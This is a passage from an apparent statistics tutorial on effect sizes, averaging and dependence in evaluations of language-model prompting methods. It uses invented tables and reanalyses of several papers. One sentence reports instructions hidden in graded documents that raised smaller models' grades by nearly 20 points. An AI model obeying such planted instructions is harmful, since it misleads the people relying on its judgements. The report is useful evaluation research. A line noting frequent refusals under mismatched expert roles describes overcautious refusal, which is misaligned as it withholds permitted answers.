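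The t statistic from the paired test is the mean difference divided by s_diff/√n, which is the same as d_z multiplied by √n. Therefore

d_z = t/√n

and the table's t of 3.01 gives 3.01/√20 = 0.67 again. The link between d_z and d_av comes from the variance formula used earlier for pairing, here for a single difference and with a correlation in place of the covariance:

s_diff² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

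where r is the correlation between the scores under the two conditions. If both conditions have the same standard deviation, s, this simplifies to 2s²(1 − r), so s_diff = s√(2(1 − r)) and

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

d_z and d_av are equal when r is 0.5, and d_z is larger when r is above 0.5. In the invented table, s_diff² is 14.9 and 2s² is 450, which makes r about 0.97. The next table shows d_z at different correlations, with the mean gain fixed at 2.6 points and the raw standard deviation at 15, which keeps d_av at 0.17.

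| Correlation between conditions | Standard deviation of differences | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.967 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.23 |

High correlations are normal in benchmark tables. In the comparison by Preet and colleagues, the best method gained 4.69 points on average over 80 cells, and the margins of error imply that raw scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points. That gives a d_av of 0.23. They report the p-value only as below one in a million, which implies a d_z of at least 0.59 and a correlation of at least 0.92.

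Lakens describes two more versions. Multiplying d_z by √(2(1 − r)) gives d_rm, which equals d_av if the two standard deviations are the same. Glass's Δ uses only the baseline's standard deviation and suits cases where the new condition changes the spread of the scores as well as their average.

### Is d_z inflated?

Lakens illustrates the dispute with invented film ratings. One film averages 8.7 out of 10 and another 7.7. If two separate groups of ten people gave these ratings, d_s is 1.13. If the same ten people gave them, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.73 and d_z is 1.50. Some statisticians regard 1.50 as an overestimate because the correlation makes the difference easier to detect without making it larger.

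Lakens replies that the values measure different things. If the distributions are normal, there is a 79% chance that a random person who saw only the first film would give a higher rating than a random person who saw only the second. There is a 93% chance that someone who saw both would prefer the first. Both figures are correct, but only the paired one may be of interest when the change takes place within individuals.

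This argument applies well to prompts, since nobody chooses between a new prompt on one model and the old prompt on another. In the invented table, a d_z of 0.67 corresponds to a 75% chance that the new prompt helps in a given cell. A d_av of 0.17 corresponds to a 55% chance that a random score under the new prompt beats an unrelated baseline score. The 75% assumes that the differences are normally distributed, though. In the table itself, the new prompt scored higher in 12 cells, the same in 4 and lower in 4.

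But d_z is a poor measure of how much a prompt helps, and is better read as a measure of how consistent the gain is. If a prompt raised scores by half a point on average, with a standard deviation of a quarter point across cells, its d_z would be 2. That is very large by the usual labels, but hardly anyone would notice the improvement.

The number of pairs a paired study needs depends on how consistent the differences are across pairs. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists. With a true d_z of 0.67, a paired t-test needs about 20 independent pairs for 80% power at the 0.05 level. A researcher who mistakenly used the d_av of 0.17 instead would plan for about 260. In the film example, 95% power requires 44 people in two separate groups but only 8 who rate both films.

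### Small samples and confidence intervals

Small samples exaggerate d on average. The sample standard deviation is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and dividing by a number that is too low raises d by more than dividing by one that is too high reduces it. Hedges' correction multiplies d by approximately

1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)

where df is the degrees of freedom, and many papers call the result Hedges' g. With 19 degrees of freedom the factor is 0.96, so the d_z of 0.67 becomes 0.65. With five pairs, and therefore 4 degrees of freedom, it is 0.80, which takes a fifth off the estimate. At 79 degrees of freedom the factor is 0.99 and makes almost no difference.

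The correction removes the average bias but not the uncertainty, which is often large. A standard confidence interval for d_z uses the noncentral t-distribution, which describes the values that t takes when the true effect is not zero. The lower limit is the true effect at which a t of 3.01 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which a t of 3.01 or less would be equally rare. Dividing both limits by √20 gives a 95% interval for d_z from 0.18 to 1.15. Even if the 20 cells were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a negligible effect to a very large one.

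Dividing the limits for the mean gain, 0.8 and 4.4 points, by the average standard deviation of 15 points gives a rough interval for d_av of 0.05 to 0.29. This ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviation. For the two groups of film raters, Lakens finds an interval from 0.16 to 2.06 and concludes that the size of the difference is still almost unknown.

### Small, medium and large

Researchers commonly call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen explains how he set these values in *A Power Primer*, a 1992 guide to choosing sample sizes. He wanted a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could probably see with the naked eye. He wanted a small effect to be noticeably smaller than that but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small was below it. He described the definitions as subjective.

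The labels were meant to help researchers calculate the required sample size, which depends on an assumed effect size, when they have no earlier results to go by. In Cohen's table, comparing two groups at 80% power and the 0.05 significance level requires 393 people per group for a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one.

Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, object that researchers have turned this last resort into a general standard for judging results. They recommend comparing an effect with others from the same field, using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of published effects as small, medium and large. One survey of social psychology put these at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65. In their collection of 182 effects from trials of the hormone oxytocin, the percentiles were 0.06, 0.23 and 0.50, so an effect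 that Cohen would call medium counts as large there. Cohen's medium effect is therefore not close to the average in every field, although he noted that it had turned out to be in various fields. Journals prefer significant results, so published effects, and the percentiles calculated from them, tend to be too large.

A further problem is that the standard deviation of benchmark scores depends on which models and tasks the researcher chose. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 across the population, so a medium difference is 7.5 points whoever runs the study. The standard deviation assumed for the invented table is also 15 points, but it might be 5 if the researcher had picked similar models and equally hard tasks, and the same gain of 2.6 points would then give a d_av of 0.52. With a mixture of very weak and very strong models, the standard deviation might be 25, and d_av would be 0.10.

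Cohen also defined the labels relative to the spread of scores within separate groups, so they mean something different when applied to d_z. With the spreads in the invented table, a d_av of 0.8 requires a gain of 12 points, but a d_z of 0.8 requires only 3.1.

Nor do the labels measure importance. Lakens gives the example of a treatment that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1.

### A reported d of 10.98

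Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model puts articles in the wrong category or misses articles that belong in one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.525 without examples and 0.866 with two. They report a d of 10.98 for this increase.

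A gain of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a standard deviation of 0.031. The paper's formula uses the pooled standard deviation of each article's contribution to F1. The paper doesn't define that contribution, and F1 is calculated over a whole set of answers, so the closest substitute is to score each article 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. These scores have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. With four categories of similar size, F1 is usually close to that share. Average F1 scores of 0.525 and 0.866 then imply standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.34, a pooled value of 0.43, and a d of 0.80.

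A value of 0.031 is about the size of a standard error, since 0.43/√200 = 0.030. The calculation probably used the standard error of the mean score instead of the standard deviation of the individual scores. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the standard deviations, but its other results fit. The table below compares the denominator implied by each reported d with the standard error calculated from the paper's confidence intervals. It shows absolute values of d.

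| Model and number of examples | Change in F1 | Reported d | Implied denominator | Standard error | d from right/wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 to 2 | +0.341 | 10.98 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0 to 2 | −0.272 | 8.1 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 0 to 1 | −0.182 | 5.3 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 to 8 | +0.052 | 2.14 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.16 |
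| Gemini Flash Lite, 0 to 2 | +0.036 | 1.70 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.12 |

The p-values provide another check. For two groups of 200, t is ten times d_s, so a d of 1.70 for Gemini would give a t of 17 and a p-value of almost zero. The paper's permutation test gave p = 0.23, which is close to the 0.22 implied by a d of 0.12 (t = 1.2). For GPT-4o-mini, the reconstructed d implies p = 0.12, the same value the paper reports. Dwivedi and Soni also estimate that detecting gains of 0.04 to 0.05 would take at least 700 articles. That is about right for a d of 0.15, but detecting a d of 1.70 would take only about seven articles per condition.

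Dwivedi and Soni recognized that 10.98 was unusual and warned against taking it literally. They attributed it to the wide gap between the averages and to "near-zero variance at zero-shot", meaning that the model failed in a consistent way when it had no examples. But right/wrong scores that average about one half have nearly the largest variance possible. Even if the zero-shot variance had been zero, the scores with two examples would have kept the pooled standard deviation above 0.24 and d below about 1.4. Pairing the articles would not explain the value either, because with a gain this large, the article-by-article differences must have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, which limits d_z to 0.72.

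The improvement is clear. The 95% intervals run from 0.46 to 0.59 without examples and from 0.82 to 0.91 with two examples, and a rise of 34 points is large. But a d based on the standard error grows with the square root of the sample size, so testing 800 articles would have roughly doubled it to 22 even if the model performed no better.

### Tiny p-values and missing variances

A large sample can also make a very small effect highly significant. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions. One had no role, one told the model to answer as a general expert in the field, and two chose one of 38 detailed expert roles to suit the question. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The overall averages ranged only from 4.349 to 4.390, and the condition with no role scored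 highest. The Friedman test, which compares the ranks of three or more paired conditions, gave p = 7.34 × 10⁻⁷, yet every d for the overall scores was below 0.12.

These results are consistent because t = d_z√n. With 1,140 questions, a d_z of 0.10 gives a t of 3.4 and a p-value below 0.001. The Friedman test has its own effect size, Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 if the questions show no agreement in how they rank the conditions to 1 if every question ranks them in the same order. Here the test statistic is 31.30 and there are four conditions, so W = 31.30/(1,140 × (4 − 1)) = 0.009.

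The overall effect is small because larger effects in opposite directions nearly cancel out. With the better of the two methods for choosing a role, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.923 (d = 0.54), while the grade for clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. Xiao and colleagues don't specify which version of d they used. The figures for depth imply a denominator of 0.53 points, which could be the standard deviation of the grades or of the differences between paired grades.

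Some studies lack the standard deviations that d requires. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted models to take on personality traits and then gave them questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5. They had only the average score for each trait, so instead of calculating d, they divided each change in score by 4, the range of the scale.

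That is a reasonable measure, but they then matched values of about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 to the conventional small, medium and large effects. A value of 0.80 on their measure is a shift of 3.2 points on a scale that spans four points. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, Cohen's large effect would be a shift of 0.8 points. That shift is 0.20 on their measure, which is below the value of about 0.25 they matched to a small effect.

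Fitz and colleagues calculated d for benchmark accuracy. Models scored 0.846 on a general knowledge test when prompted to be highly conscientious and 0.700 when prompted to be the opposite. Dividing the difference by 0.082, the standard deviation across rewordings of the prompt and repeated runs, gave a d of 1.78. Dividing it by the standard deviation of right/wrong scores on single questions would give about 0.35, because individual answers vary much more than averages do.

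### Other measures of size

Accuracy has a unit that readers understand, so the difference in percentage points is usually the best measure of how much a prompt helps. Standardizing the difference is more useful when studies measure quality on different scales, such as grades out of 5 and grades out of 100. The main weakness of percentage points, which Demšar raised, is that equal gains on different tasks may not be comparable.

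An **odds ratio** accounts for this. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds under the new condition divided by the odds under the baseline. It is 1.23 for a rise from 40% to 45% and 2.11 for a rise from 90% to 95%. Cohen's h has a similar purpose. It is the difference between the values of 2 arcsin √p for the two proportions, which is 0.10 for the first rise and 0.19 for the second. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives a rough equivalent of d.

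Odds ratios also have a paired version, which can be very different from the ordinary one. The paired version divides the number of questions the model answers correctly only under the new prompt by the number it answers correctly only under the baseline. In the comparison by Krazius and colleagues where accuracy was 71.5% with one prompt and 69.5% with the other, those counts were 5 and 1, so the paired odds ratio is 5, but the ordinary one is 1.10. Like d_z, the paired version leaves out everything the two conditions have in common, so a reader who saw only the 5 would badly overestimate the gain.

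The **rank-biserial correlation** is an effect size for the Wilcoxon test. It is the sum of the positive ranks minus the sum of the negative ranks, divided by the sum of all ranks, and it runs from −1 to 1. For the invented table it is (170.5 − 39.5)/210 = 0.62. Dropping the four zero differences before ranking would raise it to 0.73, so a paper should state how it treated them.

An extreme value affects these measures differently. The last column below shows the earlier case where Model C gains 41 points in arithmetic instead of 11.

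| Measure | Invented table | With a gain of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in points | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| d_av, if the raw standard deviation stays at 15 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| d_z | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The larger gain lowers d_z just as it lowered t, while the rank-biserial correlation is as unaffected as the Wilcoxon test.

### What to report

Readers can recalculate every version of d from five numbers: the mean difference, the standard deviation of the raw scores under each condition, the standard deviation of the differences, and the number of pairs. They also need to know what each pair represents, such as a single question or a whole benchmark, because the same gain can give very different values of d. A paper should name the version of d it reports and state whether it applied Hedges' correction.

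An exact t can replace the standard deviation of the differences, but a p-value reported only as below some threshold cannot. A correlation works only if the paper reports enough decimals. In the invented table, r is 0.967, which gives a d_z of 0.67. Rounding r to 0.97 would raise d_z to 0.71, and truncating it to 0.96 would lower d_z to 0.61.

For right/wrong scores, four counts are enough to calculate both accuracies, both odds ratios and d_z: the number of questions answered correctly under both conditions, under neither, under only the first, and under only the second. For a table of cells, the simplest solution is to publish the raw scores, which is only 40 numbers for four models, five tasks and two conditions.

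A report on the invented table could then read: "The new prompt raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across 20 model-task cells (standard deviation of the differences 3.86; 95% interval 0.8 to 4.4, treating cells as independent). Raw scores had a standard deviation of 15 points under each condition. Without small-sample correction, d_z was 0.67 and d_av was 0.17."

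## Averaging over questions, tasks and models

The 2.6 points in that summary are the last in a series of averages, each of which discards information.

| Averaging step | Result | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs into a question score | Share of runs in which the model is right | Which run each answer came from |
| Questions into a cell | Accuracy of one model on one task | Which questions changed, and how reliably the model answers each |
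| Cells into a task mean | Average gain on one task | Differences between models |
| Cells into a model mean | Average gain for one model | Differences between tasks |
| All cells into a grand mean | One number for the method | Whether the gain is general or concentrated |

For right/wrong answers, the first step loses little information. If a model is right in 20 of 25 runs, its question score is 80%, and the score leaves out only which five runs failed. The step loses more information for graded answers, because grades of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three grades of 3.

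Averaging questions into a cell can hide a loss of reliability. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, each 25 times per condition. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "Think step by step" rather than answer immediately raised its average accuracy by 13.5 points, the largest gain among the five models without built-in reasoning. But the share of questions it got right in all 25 runs fell significantly. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share fell by 17.2 points.

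Suppose a new prompt raises a model's chance of a right answer from 10% to 60% on a hard question and lowers it from 100% to 95% on an easy one. Average accuracy rises from 55% to 77.5%. But the chance of 25 right answers in a row falls from 100% to 28% on the easy question and stays near zero on the hard one. A company that needs the right answer every time would be worse off with the new prompt.

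Gains and losses on different questions can also cancel. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Wharton report, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", using 100 runs per question. GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole dataset. Chance cannot explain gaps that large. With 100 runs under each wording, the standard error of the difference on one question is at most about 7 points, so the largest difference expected by chance across the 198 questions would be around 20 points.

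The evidence is weaker in the lab's third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which tested threats and offers of money. It found small overall effects and swings on single questions from +36 to −35 points. Each question had 25 runs per condition. If each swing compares one model under two prompts, the standard error can reach 14 points, and the largest of 100 to 200 chance differences could be 35 to 40 points. Some of these swings may therefore be due to chance.

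### Task means and model means

In the invented table, the task means are 9, 4, 1, 0 and −1 points, and the model means are 2.8, 2.0, 3.6 and 2.0. The task means span ten points and the model means only 1.6. Differences between task means account for 92% of the squared distances from the grand mean, and differences between model means for 3%. Mixed-effects models, covered later, estimate such shares more carefully. The grand mean of 2.6 is therefore a fair summary for each of the four models, but it is more than a point away from the mean gain on every task. For someone deciding whether to use the prompt for legal work, the law mean of zero is more relevant than the grand mean.

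The effects of other methods vary more by model. Among the three reasoning models in the chain-of-thought report, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points on o3-mini and 3.1 on o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mean change is 0.9 points, although accuracy on each model rose or fell by about 3 points.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, found a similar split when they told six models to act as experts. On 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from all five expert roles. The engineering expert, for example, added 8.9 points (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). No expert role significantly helped any of the other five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the only model to gain notably in the report on threats and payments, where a story about a mother who needs cancer treatment added close to 10 points.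 Researchers who tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash would have recommended both kinds of prompt.

The Wharton lab also found large differences between models when it hid instructions in documents that the models had to grade. According to the lab's list of publications, *Research and Insights*, the instructions had negligible effects on most frontier models but raised the grades given by older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, by nearly 20 points on average.

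Averages can also combine different kinds of failure. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials per question. Accuracy scores count these refusals as wrong answers, although a small change to the prompt might fix the refusals without correcting the wrong answers.

### Equal weight per task or per question

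The grand mean gives every task the same weight. Suppose the five tasks have 200, 200, 400, 1,000 and 200 questions. Pooling all 2,000 questions would give a different result, because half of them are about law.

| Task | Questions | Mean gain | Weight per task | Weight per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200 | 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Logic | 200 | 4 | 20% | 10% |
| Medicine | 400 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
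| Law | 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Trivia | 200 | −1 | 20% | 10% |
| **Weighted mean** | | | **2.6** | **1.4** |

The 2.6 points estimate the gain on a typical task, if the five tasks are examples of the kinds of work the researcher cares about. The 1.4 points estimate the gain on a question drawn at random from this pool. That is useful if real questions arrive in the same proportions, but a benchmark's size usually reflects how many questions its makers could collect. A company that knows its own mix of questions can weight the tasks by that mix instead. If 70% of its questions are medical, 20% are logic problems and 10% are arithmetic, the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.4 points.

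Equal weight per task makes the result more sensitive to small benchmarks. The smallest of the ten datasets used by Preet and colleagues has only 30 questions, so with equal weight per dataset, one answer on it moves a model's average by 0.33 points. If every question counted equally, one answer would move the average by 0.02 points. The weighting also changes the scores themselves. Under the baseline prompt, the eight models without built-in reasoning averaged 48.27% with equal weight per dataset and 50.5% with equal weight for each of the 4,348 questions.

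A third option is to average within categories first. Suppose arithmetic and logic form a category called reasoning, with a mean of 6.5 points, and the other three tasks form one called knowledge, with a mean of 0. The average of the two categories is then 3.25 points. The researcher's choice of categories has added 0.65 points to the result with no change in the data.

None of these weightings is correct in general. Equal weight per task is the natural starting point for a claim about new tasks. If a paper reports the mean for each task, readers can apply their own weights.

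### Tables with missing cells

Weights can also change by accident when some cells are empty. Preet and colleagues ran the baseline on 244 cells, but they ran every prompting method on only 120 of them. The baseline averaged 60.79% over its 244 cells. Their strongest method, Self-Analogical, averaged 52.96% on the 80 cells without built-in reasoning and 70.46% on the 40 cells with it, or 58.79% over all 120. A reader who compared the two overall averages would conclude that the method lowered scores by two points.

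On the same 120 cells, the baseline averaged 55.79%, so the method actually gained three points. The baseline's other 124 cells, mostly from hosted reasoning models, averaged about 65.6%. They raised its overall average but provide no information about the method. Matched comparisons, such as the one on the 80 cells where the baseline averaged 48.27%, exclude those 124 cells.

Working with cell differences avoids this mistake, since a cell with only one score has no difference to average. But the mean still depends on which differences are missing. If the arithmetic runs had failed for Models C and D, the mean of the remaining 18 differences in the invented table would be 1.8 points instead of 2.6. Averaging within each task first would give arithmetic a mean of 8.5, from Models A and B, and the mean of the five task means would be 2.5. This is close to 2.6 because the models gain similar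 amounts on the same task. If only Model C had gained on arithmetic, no average of the other cells could have recovered its missing result.

### Common scales

Demšar objected that a point on one task may not be worth the same as a point on another. Scoring every task from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions about tables, all scored from 0 to 1. The models ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 on a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, but only from 0.09 to 0.17 on one that asks for descriptions of scientific tables. In a plain average, the first dataset separates the models far more than the second does.

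Researchers therefore often rescale scores before averaging them. A **chance-corrected score** sets guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 1:

(y − b) / (1 − b)

where y is the score and b is the score expected from guessing. A gain of 6 points becomes 12 on true/false questions, 8 on questions with four options and 6.7 on questions with ten. Some versions replace negative results with zero, which distorts gains near the level of chance. If a model rises from 23% to 27% on four-option questions, its corrected gain is 5.3 points without this rule and 2.7 with it.

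A **z-score** is a score minus the average score on that task, divided by the standard deviation of the scores on that task. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 points in arithmetic and 2 points in medicine. The gain of 9 points in arithmetic then becomes 0.3, and the gain of 1 point in medicine becomes 0.5, so medicine appears to benefit more. As with d_av, the result depends on which models the researcher included. Min-max scaling divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so its scale depends on just two of the models.

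Within a task, z-scores, min-max scaling and unclipped chance correction each divide every gain by the same constant. Using them therefore amounts to weighting the tasks, though the weights are harder to see.

With **log-odds**, the weight depends on where the model starts. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a change in them is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The same gain in percentage points counts for more near 0% and 100%, sometimes too much. A model that goes from 198 to 199 right answers out of 200 gains 0.70, while one that goes from 40% to 55% gains 0.61, even though the single extra answer could easily be luck. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so researchers commonly add half a right answer and half a wrong one before calculating.

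Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared chance correction, z-scores, min-max scaling and raw scores, but not log-odds, as part of a larger study of evaluation choices. They tested 26 small models on 80 tasks in four languages over the course of training. They judged each combination of choices by whether scores rose during training, whether they were clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of the models stayed stable.

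No scale was consistently best. When tasks were scored by accuracy, chance correction and raw scores clearly did better than z-scores and min-max scaling. When they were scored by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the four scales did about equally well. Averaging over tasks and averaging over categories also gave similar results, with averaging over tasks doing better in 56% of comparisons. These criteria favour scores that clearly show progress in training, which is a different aim from measuring the effect of a prompt, but the results still give little reason to replace percentage points with z-scores.

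Evaluation choices that each have little effect can have a large effect together. In one comparison by Qian and colleagues, two evaluation setups produced nearly opposite rankings of six Norwegian models, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6. With no ties, this means the setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The setups differed in five ways, including the scale and the method of averaging, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the scale or the averaging method alone.

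### Counting wins

A researcher can count the cells in which a method wins without putting the scores on a common scale. The result then depends heavily on which cells the study contains, as the experiment by Leviathan and colleagues shows.

They tested seven models on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and each of these was used twice, once with the question before the answer options and once with the options first. This gives ten test sets and 70 combinations of model and test set, which produced 47 significant wins (p below 0.1) and no losses.

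Five of the ten test sets favoured repetition by design. In three of them, the options came first, so a model read them before the question, and a second copy of the prompt let it read them again with the question already in context. The other two were tasks that Leviathan and colleagues built to demonstrate the method: finding the 25th name in a list, and identifying which item stands between two others. These five test sets supply 35 of the 70 combinations. Even if repetition won all 35, at least 12 of its 47 wins came from the other 35 combinations, which used ordinary question order and two mathematics benchmarks. That is still far more than chance would produce, but 12 wins out of 35 would be much less striking than 47 out of 70. Leviathan and colleagues did find smaller gains when the question came first.

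When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition had 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 neutral results. If repetition made no difference and the tests were independent, about three of the 28 p-values would still fall below the threshold, and six or more would do so about 6% of the time. Leviathan and colleagues call these results "neutral to slightly positive", which seems fair.

A count of significant wins also depends on the number of questions. Suppose two prompts disagree on 10% of questions and the new one scores 3 percentage points higher. On 1,000 questions, McNemar's statistic is 30²/100 = 9, which is a clear win. On 200 questions it is 6²/20 = 1.8, which is neutral. The same improvement would count as a win on the law task but not on the arithmetic task. Adding more tasks of the same size would not help, because the proportion of significant wins would stay about the same.

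Preet and colleagues counted every win regardless of significance, which removes the effect of benchmark size but treats a gain of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 76. Their 30 wins and 45 losses for repetition therefore cannot be compared directly with the 47 wins and no losses. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither improved nor degraded performance on three question-answering datasets. As Leviathan and colleagues point out, that experiment repeated only the question, not the rest of the prompt. An average gain for each test set, with its standard error, would make the three studies easier to compare than any count.

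### Combining p-values and effect sizes

Another approach is to test each dataset separately and then combine the results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did this to compare models, and the same method would work for prompts. They took about 100 examples from each dataset and presented every table in 35 ways, such as in HTML or with the rows shuffled. This gave 3,500 paired scores per dataset for any two models (2,765 for one smaller dataset). They then calculated a Wilcoxon p-value and a paired d for each pair of models on each dataset.

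They combined the ten p-values with the harmonic mean, which is the number of p-values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The smallest values dominate this average. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and nine of 0.5 give 10/(1,000 + 18), or about 0.01. They averaged the effect sizes by giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

All 91 pairs of models differed significantly, while nearly every combined d was below 0.5. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the large sample explains the contrast. With 3,500 pairs treated as independent, a d of 0.05 gives a t of about 3. (The pairs are not independent, since the same 100 examples recur in every format.)

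The combined p-value also has no direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both averaged 0.50 over the ten datasets, and each scored higher on five. Claude's largest lead was 0.68 to 0.60, and GPT-4o's was 0.43 to 0.37. Combining two-sided p-values counts both gaps as evidence of a difference, so the result can be highly significant even when the average difference is zero. A significant combined p-value for a prompting method therefore doesn't establish that the prompt helps.

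A paired d on single answers is low even when the gap in accuracy is wide. If two models disagree on 30% of right/wrong questions, one has to lead by about 24 points before d reaches 0.5. The values of d therefore need to be interpreted with care, including by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who take them as a sign that the practical differences between most models are small.

### A prediction for a new task

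Random-effects meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies and allows the true effect to differ between them. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials. For a prompting method, each task takes the place of a trial, and the analysis estimates both the average gain and how much the true gain varies from task to task.

Each task mean needs a standard error. Suppose it is 2 points for the tasks with 200 questions, and therefore about 1.4 points for medicine and 0.9 for law. The simplest analysis assumes one true gain for all tasks and weights each task by 1 divided by its squared standard error. These weights are proportional to the numbers of questions, so the result is again 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.6. But task means of 9 and 0 are too far apart to be estimates of the same number, so the interval is much too narrow for a claim about tasks in general.

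A random-effects analysis has three steps:

1. Estimate the variance of the true gains, τ². The five task means have a variance of 16.3, and their squared standard errors average 2.96. One simple method subtracts the second from the first, which gives τ² = 13.3, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.
2. Weight each task by 1/(τ² + SE²), where SE is its standard error. Because τ² is much larger than any SE², the weights are nearly equal. Law gets 23%, medicine 21% and the others 19% each.
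3. Calculate the weighted mean, which is 2.5 points, and its standard error, which is 1.8.

With a t-distribution on 4 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −2.5 to 7.4 points. This interval is about the mean over all tasks of this kind. Someone with one new task needs a **prediction interval**, which also includes the variation between tasks:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE<sub>mean</sub>²)

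Here the interval is 2.5 ± 2.78 × 4.07, or from −8.9 to 13.8 points. Some textbooks use 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a wider interval, from −10.5 to 15.4 points. More questions per task would hardly narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from τ² and from having only five tasks to estimate it.

The lower limit looks too pessimistic, since no task in the table lost more than one point on average. The formula assumes that true gains follow a normal distribution, so the large gain in arithmetic widens the interval equally in both directions. Five tasks are too few to check that assumption well. A researcher who had predicted in advance that the prompt would help only with reasoning could analyse the two kinds of task separately, but would then have only two reasoning tasks and three knowledge tasks from which to predict the gain on a new task of either kind.

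## Scores that are not independent

The interval for the average gain based on the five task means runs from −2.5 to 7.4 points, which includes zero, but the t-test on the 20 cells of the same table gave a p-value of about 0.007. The results conflict because the t-test assumes that the cells are independent, meaning that knowing one gain does not help to predict another. In the invented table, Models A, B and C gained 9, 8 and 11 points in arithmetic. Those gains allow a good guess at Model D's gain of 8, so the fourth arithmetic cell adds little evidence to the other three.

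Scores are not independent when they share a source. Researchers who compare prompts often run a model several times on the same questions, use several questions about the same passage, or test several models on the same task. The models may also share a developer, training data, or an earlier model from which they were adapted. Ignoring these links usually makes the standard error too small.

### One table, three units

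The simplest remedy is to average the observations that share a source and test the averages. The rows below show the paired t-test on the invented table for three different units of analysis. The mean gain is 2.6 points in every row.

| Unit | Values | Standard deviation | Standard error | t | p | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 20 cell differences | 3.86 | 0.86 | t(19) = 3.01 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
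| Tasks | 9, 4, 1, 0, −1 | 4.04 | 1.81 | t(4) = 1.44 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Models | 2.8, 2.0, 3.6, 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.38 | t(3) = 6.79 | 0.007 | 3.39 |

When tasks are the unit of analysis, the gain is far from significant. The task means vary about as much as the cells do, but there are only five of them, so the standard error doubles. This test is about whether the same models would gain on new tasks, and the table provides little evidence that they would.

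With models as the unit, four observations are enough for a p-value of 0.007. All four models attempted the same five tasks, so every model's average includes the same large gain in arithmetic and the same small loss in trivia, and the averages vary only because the models differ. The test supports a claim that similar models would gain on these five tasks, but it provides no evidence about a sixth task. The d_z is as high as 3.39 because averaging removes the variation between tasks, while the mean gain is still 2.6 points.

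The tests on cells and on models give the same p-value by coincidence. The test on cells would suit a study with 20 models and 20 tasks in which each model attempted a different task. No prompting study works that way, so the cell-level result doesn't match either claim a reader is likely to care about.

### The design effect

We can calculate how much information is lost when observations are dependent. Suppose the data consist of k clusters of m observations each. Every observation has variance σ², and any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, called the intraclass correlation. Observations in different clusters are independent.

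The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each cluster contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of its total is

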